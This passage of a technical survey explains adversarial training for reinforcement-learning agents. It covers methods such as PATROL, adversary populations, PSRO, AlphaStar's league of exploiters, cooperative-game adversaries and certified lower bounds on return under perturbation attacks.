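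Fictitious play assumes that the learner finds a true best response each time. Reinforcement learning may miss it, and then the agent gets no practice against that attack. Missing the best response can also make estimates of exploitability too low. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly for small games, but for larger ones it trains a new opponent against the frozen policy and uses that opponent's gains as an estimate.

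People can sometimes find weaknesses that a training method missed. In the fighting-game experiments in *Reinforcement Learning*, new opponents eventually beat every method's agents. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently, by staying on the defensive and throwing low kicks at the right moments.

Training can also stop at a *local* equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change but at least one would gain from a large one. One of the test games in the PATROL paper by Guo and colleagues is an example, although they list its solution as a true equilibrium. One player chooses $x$ and wants $f$ to be low, while the other chooses $y$ and wants it to be high, both between −50 and 50:

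$$f(x,y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2$$

At the listed solution, $x = 6$ and $y = 0$, $f$ is −108, and small changes don't help either player. But if the first player jumps to $x = -5$, $f$ falls to −350, and at $x = -50$ it falls to −147,500. Staying at $y = 0$ guarantees the second player at least −108 only if $x$ is −3 or higher.

An equilibrium policy must also respond well in situations that its usual opponents never create. Self-play gives the agent little or no experience of these situations, and a later adversary can steer the game towards them, like the blocker that beat the self-play runner by lying on the ground. (Superhuman Go programs have lost to unusual play too.)

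Finally, the network may be unable to represent the equilibrium policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a network that always outputs a single move has an exploitability of 1 no matter how long it trains.

### PATROL

PATROL, the method Guo and colleagues developed, tries to push both sides towards an equilibrium by training each policy against the strongest opponent available. It keeps $K$ policies for each player and works as follows:

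1. For each policy, find the opponent among the $K$ candidates that lowers its return most.
2. Train the policy against that opponent for a set number of updates. (PATROL uses proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.)
3. Update a network that estimates the players' returns, and go back to step 1.
4. When training ends, play all the policies against each other and keep the strongest one for each player.

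The proof follows a quantity very like the bracket in the formula for a pair's exploitability:

$$E = \max_{k} J(\pi_k, \nu) - \min_{k} J(\pi, \nu_k)$$

The difference is that the best replies come from the $K$ candidates, not from all possible policies. Under the proof's assumptions, each update moves the pair closer to an equilibrium as long as $E$ is above zero. Training ends at an approximate equilibrium, whose error depends on how accurately the network estimates returns.

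The proof covers two-player zero-sum games where both players move simultaneously. It assumes that returns change smoothly with the policies, that the learning rate stays within certain bounds, and that the program plays enough episodes to estimate returns well. It also assumes that $K$ is large enough for the candidates to include a true best response to the final policy.

This last assumption is very demanding, because a true best response is the future adversary the developers are worried about. Suppose the only candidates in rock-paper-scissors are "always play rock" and "always play scissors". If both players play rock, $E$ is zero because neither candidate beats rock, but the true exploitability is 1. Further training might still discover paper, but $E$ would not show that paper was missing. The main experiments used $K = 2$.

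In seven small test games, PATROL reached the listed solution every time, while self-play and fictitious play often failed to converge. But one of those solutions was the local equilibrium at $x = 6$, $y = 0$, so PATROL can converge to an exploitable point.

The larger tests covered the four robot games from the earlier attacks, a version of Pong and StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained new adversaries against them with two attack methods, for up to 30 million steps in the robot games. The new adversaries' average win rate against a PATROL agent never exceeded that of the agent's own training partner. Against self-play agents, however, adversaries trained with the standard attack won more often than the agents' training partners had. PATROL's advantage over self-play was small in Sumo Ants, where attacks seldom succeed.

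PATROL agents also played better in ordinary matches. In Kick and Defend, an existing self-play agent won 52% of games against a new self-play agent but only 12% against the PATROL agent in the same role. Training took about 1.8 times as long, or 41.5 hours instead of 24 in You Shall Not Pass.

Even an exact equilibrium policy can lose most of its games if the rules favour the other side. PATROL's first player in You Shall Not Pass won only 24% of games against its partner. The equilibrium guarantee means that a new adversary should not lower this win rate, but that may not be enough for a developer who needs the agent to win.

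*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 study of bystander attacks in StarCraft II, tested PATROL outside its assumptions. With one defender and one known adversary in a zero-sum game, the PATROL agent won 82% of games under attack. When the researchers changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, it won only 38%, although it still won 98% without an attack. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only two players. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from each.

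### Training at two speeds

Liu and colleagues look for only the agent's equilibrium strategy, because a developer needs a robust agent but has no use for an unexploitable adversary. In their basic method, the adversary first finds a full best response and the agent then makes one small improvement, which is the same order as in the procedure that worked for linear control.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with the 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 mix and shifts 0.05 of probability per round improves as follows:

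| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Adversary's best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Paper | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Paper | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Paper | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Rock | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Paper | 0.05 |

The agent then stays near the even mix, and smaller steps would bring it closer. If it had switched to its best response in the first round, it would have played scissors every time, with an exploitability of 1. Liu and colleagues compared this method with four others in which both players take small steps or both switch to best responses, and none of the four reached low exploitability.

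A faster version avoids computing full best responses. Both players update their policies in small steps, but the adversary's steps are much larger than the agent's, so the adversary stays close to a best response as the agent slowly changes. The theorem covers both versions. After enough rounds, the agent's exploitability, averaged over all the policies it had during training, is within a chosen error $\delta$ of the lowest possible. Liu and colleagues also let the attacker control the opposing player with a fixed probability at each step, and the result holds for any such probability.

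The proof has its own strong assumptions:

- The policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, not a neural network.
- Both players can calculate their gradients exactly, although Liu and colleagues expect the result to extend to estimates from sampled games.
- Games must start often enough in the states that matter. If play can reach an important state in which no game ever starts, the bound may be infinite. A walker that always starts upright could have this problem with almost any stumbling posture.

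The guarantee also applies to a policy drawn at random from the whole training run, not to the last one. The faster version requires very slow learning. In the proof, the adversary's step size is proportional to $\delta^4$ and the agent's to $\delta^8$, so halving the error $\delta$ means dividing the agent's step size by 256 and running about a thousand times as many rounds. In practice, developers would have to choose the two step sizes by experiment.

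In Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough to calculate best responses exactly, the basic method reached the lowest exploitability. The faster version came close when the adversary learned sufficiently faster than the agent. Liu and colleagues also tested the faster version on RoboSumo, in which many-legged robots wrestle. When the agent and adversary learned at equal speeds, the agent's results kept fluctuating during training, but at different speeds they soon settled. The researchers then froze the agents and trained new attackers against them, with full or partial control of the opponent. Agents trained with different speeds lost less than those trained with equal speeds, self-play or fictitious play. The theorem does not cover this result because the agents were neural networks, but the test is relevant to robustness against future adversaries because the attackers were trained after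 the agents were frozen.

### When an attacker removes moves

An equilibrium policy protects an agent only in the game it was trained for. Suppose an attacker prevents an agent from playing paper in rock-paper-scissors. The agent's best policy is then to play rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which still loses an average of a third of a point per game to a best-responding opponent. If it played rock and scissors equally often, it would lose an average of half a point per game to an opponent who always played rock. The attack has lowered the value of the game to the agent from 0 to −1/3, and training cannot recover the difference.

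*When Actions Disappear* studied this kind of attack on self-play agents, mostly in poker. The adversary sees the agent's situation and removes legal moves before the agent chooses, always leaving at least one. In each of 20 to 25 training rounds, the agent learns from 500 games played with moves removed, and the adversary is updated once.

Neural fictitious self-play gave little protection. In a ten-card version of Leduc hold'em, an agent trained this way lost 0.13 points per hand before the attack and 1.89 under it. Removing moves at random increased the loss only to 0.89. In a longer run, a fictitious-play agent did not recover after another 15,000 games of training under the attack.

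An agent that has trained under the attack can lose more than one facing it for the first time. In the six-card game, an agent using a simpler learning method lost 0.58 points per hand when it first faced the missing moves and 2.65 after training with them. Its opponent was also learning and may have learned to exploit the agent's reduced choices. The paper concludes that self-play makes the attack more harmful, but its direct test is weak. In Kuhn poker, the agent lost 0.98 points against an opponent that kept learning and 0.84 against a frozen one, with overlapping margins of error.

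The paper doesn't calculate the value of the games with moves removed, so it is also unclear how much of these losses a better agent could have avoided. Some were avoidable, since agents that trained with moves randomly unavailable lost 1.82 points per hand under attack instead of 2.45. Training on a set of fixed random restrictions did not help. All the games had at most five actions per decision, so the results may not carry over to robots, where an attacker would have to block a range of torques instead of a single move.

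## Training against a population of adversaries

An agent that trains against one adversary can come to rely on that adversary's habits. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. Suppose the robot earns these invented returns:

| | North wind | South wind | Even mix of both |
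|---|---|---|---|
| Brace against a north wind | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Brace against a south wind | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the wind always comes from the north during training, the agent learns to brace against it and earns a return of 10. A later adversary can reduce the return to 0 by making the wind come from the south. But if either wind is equally likely and the agent can't tell which is coming, bracing earns only 5 on average, so walking carefully is better. Walking carefully is the best choice when the chance of a north wind is between 30% and 70%.

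Careful walking is also the max-min choice, since it guarantees 7. An agent that takes turns learning with a single adversary may never discover it, because bracing scores higher whenever the wind has a known direction. The adversary could in principle randomise the direction, but adversaries for simulated robots usually output an average force plus noise redrawn at every step. If the noise is small, the direction is still predictable, and if it is large, the gusts roughly cancel out over an episode, which the agent learns to expect. A single adversary of this kind cannot produce a strong wind that blows from one unpredictable side for a whole episode, but two adversaries can if the program picks one at random for each episode.

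### Drawing an adversary for each episode

Vinitsky and colleagues call their method RAP, for robustness via adversary populations. It works as follows:

1. Create one agent and $n$ adversaries, each with its own random starting weights.
2. At the start of each episode, pick one adversary at random and let it play until the episode ends.
3. After a batch of episodes, update the agent using all of them, and each adversary using only the episodes it played.
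4. Repeat from step 2.

The game is zero-sum, and each adversary adds its own numbers to the agent's torques, up to a quarter of the agent's own maximum. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \nu_i)$$

Each adversary affects only its own term of the sum. If every adversary found an exact best response, all the terms would be equal and the formula would reduce to the ordinary max-min criterion. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* for an agent that trains against the worst adversary in a group. The ideal agent is therefore the same with a population as with a single adversary. A population helps because real adversaries get stuck on one line of attack. When the walking robot learns to brace against the north wind, the population may already include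 an adversary that blows from the south.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues checked whether agents had overfitted to their adversaries by repeating the training with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other chance events. They then tested each agent against the adversaries from the other runs. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against their own adversary but far worse against any other, while agents trained with three adversaries did well against all of them.

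This test is easier than facing a fresh adversary, because the swapped adversaries had never trained against the agent they were attacking. The scores for the three-adversary agents are averages over all three adversaries from a run, which could hide one that does severe damage. Those adversaries may also have been weaker, since each played only about a third of the episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, but point out that the agents also did better in tests without an adversary, where the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction. The table shows average rewards over ten seeds. The researchers used the validation conditions to choose their training settings and kept the test conditions for the end.

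| Robot and conditions | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, test | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, test | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
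| Ant, test | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries made a large difference only on Hopper, where one adversary slightly lowered the validation reward compared with ordinary training, while three raised it by 73%. On Ant, the validation gains were below 2%, and a single adversary achieved most of the improvement in the test conditions. Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant, but it had an advantage because its agents trained on exactly the range of masses and frictions used for validation. It did worst on HalfCheetah, where the agent learned to run well on slippery floors at the expense of other conditions.

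In RARL, a single adversary improved robustness more reliably. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this was because the RARL researchers carefully chose where the adversary could apply force.

### How many adversaries?

On Hopper, reward in the test conditions rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined up to eleven, the most that fit in memory. Total training stayed the same, so each of eleven adversaries played in only about one episode in eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues think the agent learned to exploit these undertrained adversaries, but they did not test this explanation separately.

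With a large population, the agent can also get too little practice against the most damaging adversaries. If only one adversary in ten can topple the robot, the agent meets that attack in a tenth of its episodes. Training only against the worst adversary would avoid this, but the agent might then focus on a disturbance that would rarely occur in reality. Dong and colleagues compromise by training on the average over the $k$ most damaging adversaries. In each round, they measure the agent's return against all the adversaries, update the $k$ worst, and then train the agent against the worst $k$. RAP is the special case in which $k$ equals the population size. In experiments on simulated robots, the new method produced more robust agents than RAP.

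Dong and colleagues also considered using a large set of random, untrained adversaries. If a random adversary has probability $p$ of being nearly as damaging as the worst one, a set of $m$ contains at least one such adversary with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. To be 95% sure of including one, developers would need 299 adversaries if $p$ is 1%, and about 3,000 if $p$ is 0.1%. For an adversary with thousands of network weights, $p$ is probably much smaller still, so in practice developers have to train the adversaries.

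### Making attacks more expensive

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested population training against newly trained adversaries. They trained every opponent for as many steps as the agent so that none would be undertrained. Training alternates between all the opponents learning against a frozen agent and the agent learning against all the frozen opponents. The opponents differ only in their random seeds.

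One of their two test games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a light beam. The researchers trained agents for 25 million steps, by self-play or against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 adversaries. They then froze the agents, trained adversaries against them for up to 50 million steps, and recorded how long the adversaries took to start winning on average.

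Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps against self-play agents and almost twice as many against agents trained with 80 opponents. The results were noisy, and each additional 20 opponents tended to help less than the previous 20. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Those attacking self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable training of the adversaries. If they are right, a better attack method might remove the self-play agents' apparent advantage.

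In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Here the population-trained agents did about as well against new adversaries as self-play agents did against their own training partners. Increasing the population from two opponents to as many as 16 brought no clear further benefit.

With $n$ opponents, the total amount of training is $n+1$ times the agent's own. For 80 opponents, that is about 2 billion steps, and it forces an attacker to train for perhaps 15 million extra steps. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile. A company can limit how often outsiders query its agent, which makes each extra step harder to get, and many attackers have few resources. Once an agent has stopped improving, further self-play usually brings little benefit, whereas a larger population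 gives the developers a way to use spare computing power.

Czempin and Gleave expect the number of adversaries needed to depend more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many numbers describe its state. Simple Push allows only a few strategies, which would explain why two opponents were enough. If they are right, a complicated robot with few ways to fall might need fewer adversaries than a simple game with many distinct strategies.

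### Building a population from best responses

Instead of starting with a full population and hoping that its members turn out different, developers can add opponents one at a time, each trained to beat the policies found so far. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds a best response. The method repeats a loop:

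1. Play every known policy for one side against every known policy for the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the small game in the table, which gives each side a mixture of its known policies.
3. For each side, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the table and return to step 1.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock and learn exact best responses, the loop finishes quickly:

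| Round | Known moves | Equilibrium among them | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Even mix | No move gains anything | 0 |

With exact best responses, the loop reaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it does here. In practice, an attack that reinforcement learning misses is never added to the table. The finished agent is usually a mixture, which picks one of its policies at random at the start of each game.

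Developers can also change how the loop weights the known policies. If the new policy trains only against the latest opponent, the loop can cycle, as plain self-play does. If it trains against all past opponents equally, the method becomes fictitious play. Training against the equilibrium mixture avoids practice against outdated opponents, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that the new policy may then play badly in situations the mixture never creates. They therefore give every known policy at least a small probability.

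Each round requires a new training run for each side, and the table grows quickly. With 20 policies per side, it has 400 entries, each an average over many games. Lanctot and colleagues also developed a faster version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and does not use the full table.

They tested this version by pairing players from training runs with different random seeds in a form of Laser Tag where players lose no points when hit. For players trained together in the ordinary way, switching to partners from other runs lowered their combined reward by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. With the new method, the losses were 5.5% and 15%. In two related games without tagging, even players trained in the ordinary way lost almost nothing, so overfitting to a partner depends on how much the players' actions affect each other.

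In Leduc hold'em, PSRO methods improved faster than neural fictitious self-play early on, but neural fictitious self-play eventually reached lower exploitability. PSRO did better against weak, fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO trades some safety for the ability to adapt to different styles of play.

Researchers are still trying to make the method more efficient. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the number of games it needs, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes game simulation. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the policies.

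### AlphaStar's exploiters

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program by the company DeepMind, trained in a population whose members had different jobs. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this population the league. It contained frozen copies of earlier players and twelve learners of three types:

- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, had to become good all-round players. About half their games were against past players of every type, and most of the others were against current main agents.
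- Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents. When an exploiter could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the program saved a copy in the league and reset the exploiter to a network that imitated human players.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. The program sometimes reset them too.

Because of the resets, the main agents kept facing something close to a new adversary. The exploiters didn't have to play well in general, so they could specialise in attacks that a sensible all-round player would never try.

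The league also made sure that the main agents practised against opponents who could beat them. When agent $A$ needed a past opponent, the program chose $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)\big)^{p}$$

where a larger $p$ focuses more on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of two opponents and 30% against a third. With $p = 2$, it would play 96% of these games against the third opponent, compared with 33% if all were equally likely. Vinyals and colleagues added this rule because an agent could maintain a good average score while ignoring one rare exploit.

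Smaller experiments tested the value of the exploiters. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Under the standard Elo formula, an agent with this 284-point advantage would win about 84% of games against the weaker one. The league also became less exploitable with each addition.

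In the full training run, each learner used 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests the main agents were getting harder to exploit. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. But these matches were anonymous, so opponents could not study AlphaStar and prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues note that the results do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is when someone plays it repeatedly.

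The exploiters had no particular strategy to aim for. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave them specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league.

### The newest adversary or all of them?

RAP and AlphaStar keep many opponents in play so that the agent doesn't forget old attacks. Quick and colleagues compared this approach with two alternatives for their two-turbine wind farm controller:

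- In the "arms race", each controller trained only against the newest adversary.
- In the pool method, it trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random noise, each with equal probability.
- In simultaneous training, one controller and one adversary learned together throughout.

Surprisingly, the arms race produced the most robust controller, which still gained 7.9% in its worst test, while the competing controllers lost 32% and 39% in theirs. The pool method did best without an adversary in nearly all rounds, but after the eighth round its controllers also lost that ability. Simultaneous training settled into a state where the adversary dominated the controller.

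Forgetting was also a serious problem in the arms race. Its controllers became much worse in ordinary conditions over the first four rounds and recovered only later. The controller from the sixth round could no longer handle random noise, and the one from the ninth failed when nothing was attacking it. The successful controller came from the seventh round, so stopping one or two rounds earlier or later would have produced a different result.

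The comparison doesn't justify discarding old adversaries in general. For each method, Quick and colleagues picked the controller with the best average result against adversaries from the experiment, then reported its results against the strongest of those adversaries. This favours a method whose controllers vary a lot, because one of them may do well by luck. The pool may also have done worse because the controller met the newest adversary less often as the pool grew. Choosing harder opponents more often, as AlphaStar did, might have helped, but they did not try it.

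### Do different seeds produce different attacks?

RAP and the method of Czempin and Gleave both rely on chance to make the adversaries differ, which sometimes works. In Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test, adversaries from other seeds did serious damage to agents trained with a single adversary, so they must have found something that the agents' own adversaries had missed. But Vinitsky and colleagues expect all the adversaries to turn out the same if the agent has only one weakness. A population of 16 can then be little better than a population of two, as in Simple Push.

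A new seed also leaves the adversary's other training settings unchanged, such as its learning rate. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained 2,328 sensor attackers against each of their simulated robots, using many different settings. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent often worked badly against another. If all the adversaries in a population share settings that work badly against the agent, adding seeds may only add more weak attacks. Andam and colleagues used their attackers to test agents, so it is still unclear how much varied settings would help in training.

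Developers could instead select for differences directly, but they must then decide what counts as different. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compared several definitions in Pong and two chasing games. Its program evolves small neural networks for one side against 50 fixed opponents, collects up to 1,000 candidates, and picks 50 of them as the next opponents for the other side.

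One way to pick adversaries is to look for varied behaviour. An image model compares pictures of the candidates' games, and the program keeps strong candidates whose games look different. Another method, called *ranking*, has every candidate play the same 50 opponents, then ranks those opponents for each candidate by how well it did against them. The program groups candidates with similar rankings and keeps the best of each group. Two adversaries that succeed against the same opponents therefore count as the same challenge, even if they move in completely different ways.

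Ranking gave the best results, even though the other methods could play just as many games in total. In a game where a fast but clumsy cat chases a slower, more agile mouse, these were the typical win rates of the best cat from each method:

| How the program picked opponents | Best cat's win rate |
|---|---|
| Ranking | 57% |
| Different-looking behaviour | 42% |
| At random | 40% |

Across the three games, picking opponents that behaved differently was no better than picking at random. A developer who sees varied movements in an adversary population therefore can't conclude that the agent is facing varied attacks. A table of the adversaries' results against several agents would be more informative.

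No player in these experiments beat every opponent. The players also seem to have had few distinct ways to win, since three or fewer opponents could typically defeat every member of a set of 50 at least once. Anne and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the games or the small networks. But the sets chosen by ranking were stronger than their individual members. In a typical run, at least one of the 50 cats could catch any given mouse, although no single cat could catch them all.

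### Games that are not zero-sum

In all the training methods above except AlphaStar's imitation of human players, a useful adversary is one that makes the agent do badly. If the players need to cooperate, however, an adversary can achieve this simply by refusing to take part. The following game is modelled on an example by Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Two cooks share a narrow kitchen, and both receive the reward shown:

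| | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks anticlockwise | Partner blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent walks anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always blocks the way, so the agent gets −1 whatever it does and learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage* because the adversary also ruins its own reward. A larger population would not help if every member always blocked the way.

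Their solution is to require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out blocking, which is never a best response, but allows walking in either direction. The most damaging adversary allowed walks the opposite way to the agent. The agent then learns to choose each direction half the time, which earns 0.5 on average whichever way its partner walks. In a zero-sum game, the rule changes nothing, because the most damaging adversary is already a best response to the agent.

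To enforce the rule, a method called *rational policy gradient* gives the adversary a separate training partner, the *manipulator*. The adversary learns only to maximize its reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that what the adversary learns will lower the agent's reward. It does this by calculating how a change in its play would affect the adversary's next few learning steps. The method discards the manipulator after training.

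Lauffer and colleagues tested the method as an attack in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes together. An agent trained by self-play earned 240 points with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the new adversary. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

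The researchers also used it for training, in a game where two players receive a reward for collecting coins of the same colour. They then attacked the finished agents in two ways. In one attack, they searched for any rational partner with whom the agent did badly. In the other, they searched for partners with whom the agent did badly but a different agent would have done well.

| Training | Reward under the first attack | Reward under the second attack |
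|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed completely because of self-sabotage. Self-play did slightly better than the new method under one attack but far worse under the other. Testing with only the first attack would not have revealed this weakness.

The method can also train a small population. Developers sometimes look for diverse policies by rewarding agents for doing well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents trained this way earned 240 points with a copy but 1.25 with each other. They scored so low together because they stood in front of the plates when they met a different partner, not because they had learned incompatible strategies. With manipulators, the agents earned 240 points both with copies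 and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen allows very little real variety.

The rule suits ordinary traffic, where drivers rarely want a crash. It would be a poor choice against an attacker trying to cause one, because it excludes the behaviour the attacker would use.

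## Adversaries outside the assumed set and agents that adapt in deployment

Every training method described so far leaves some attacks out, because the max-min criterion takes its minimum only over the adversaries that the threat model permits. A future attacker can surprise the agent with a better strategy from the permitted set or with something outside it. Suppose developers train the walker against false readings within 0.05 of the true ones. An attacker might find a more damaging sequence of readings within that limit, or go outside the permitted set by shifting a reading by 0.2 or oiling the floor.

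PA-AD reduced the ATLA agent's return on Ant from 5,359 without an attack to 220 while staying inside the assumed set, so an exact solution of the max-min problem would have accounted for the attack. Even an exact solution, however, guarantees nothing about changes outside the set, such as an oiled floor.

An agent may still cope with attacks from outside the set. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained simulated robots against adversaries that could move the robot's next state by at most 0.0067. They then changed the robots' mass and the floor's friction, which had stayed fixed in training. On Hopper, Walker2D and Ant, adversarial training widened the range of conditions in which the robots did well. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid (a simulated human body), it gave no clear benefit at any limit they tried. A slippery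 floor also moves the robot's next state away from the usual one, so some of these changes may have resembled what the adversary did in training. But developers can't tell in advance which robots will benefit.

### What a certificate guarantees

A trained adversary shows only that the agent's return can fall at least as far as the adversary pushed it. A *certificate* is a number that the return cannot fall below, whatever a permitted attacker does. The true worst case lies between the two:

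$$\text{certified bound} \ \le\ \min_{\nu} J(\pi,\nu) \ \le\ J(\pi,\hat\nu)$$

Here $\hat\nu$ is the best adversary anyone has trained. Calculating the bound does not require finding the worst attack, so the bound also covers future attackers, as long as they stay inside the assumed set.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, calculate such bounds for attacks on an agent's readings. Before each decision, the program adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the readings. An attacker who shifts the readings now only shifts the centre of a cloud of noise, and if the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Under an attack with budget $\epsilon$, the probability of any event can change by at most

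$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the budget equals the noise, the limit is 38 percentage points. Suppose an agent's returns always lie between 0 and 100 and average 90. The attack can then lower the average by at most about 38, so the certified bound is at least 52. If the budget is four times the noise, the limit rises to 95 percentage points and the certificate is almost worthless. Adding more noise strengthens the limit but makes the agent's ordinary decisions worse.

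The program runs many episodes with the noisy policy, records the returns, and solves a small optimisation problem to find the lowest average consistent with the limit. The result has several conditions attached:

- It applies to the policy with added noise, not to the original one.
- The budget covers the whole episode. If it limits the straight-line length of all the shifts together, an attacker who moves one reading by 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps uses 0.32.
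- It holds with 99% confidence, because the program estimates the average from a sample of episodes.
- The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first reading. Li and colleagues argue that an early error affects everything that follows. They also cite an earlier proof, for a related certificate, that reduces attacks spread over an episode to attacks that spend the whole budget at the start.

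Li and colleagues' main contribution is to certify a *risk-sensitive* score, which penalises returns that vary a lot, instead of the average return $R$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

For small $\beta$, this is roughly the average plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. With $\beta = -0.4$, a policy that always earns 5 scores 5, and one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability scores 1.7.

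They trained agents with different values of $\beta$ on spacecraft-landing, pole-balancing and machine-maintenance tasks. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary agents, especially for large attack budgets, even when the certificate was for the plain average. In the landing task, the bounds improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8.

The maintenance problem suggests why. A repair costs 2 if the machine is still running and 5 once it has failed, and the best policy is to repair when wear passes some threshold. A risk-averse agent sets a lower threshold, so a badly worn machine is far enough past it that a slightly wrong reading does not change the decision. An extremely risk-averse agent spends too much on repairs. The gains at large budgets may also have a simpler cause. The budgets in the landing task went up to 1, with noise of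 only 0.05, and at that ratio the bound depends almost entirely on an agent's worst episodes, which risk-averse training improves.

### A set that is too wide

A per-step budget lets an attacker push the walker's torso reading up by the full amount and then down by the full amount 0.008 seconds later. Real disturbances rarely reverse this quickly. For example, a south-easterly wind does not become north-westerly within a second. An agent that prepares for such reversals may be needlessly cautious.

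Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If $p_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy both

$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$. For the walker, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.01$, the adversary needs ten steps to move an error from one extreme to the other. An agent with memory could in principle use this limit. If it infers that the current reading is 0.04 too high, it can predict that the next one will be between 0.03 and 0.05 too high.

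Their training method, GRAD, builds populations from best responses, as PSRO does, with an adversary that must obey both limits. In each round, the agent and the adversary each train for many iterations, whereas ATLA alternates between them after short updates. This takes a lot of computation, which Liang and colleagues describe as a limitation for complex tasks.

The researchers then trained new adversaries from scratch against the finished agents, some under only the standard limit and some under both limits ("gradual" attacks). The table compares GRAD with WocaR-RL, the earlier method that uses a worst-case critic instead of an adversary.

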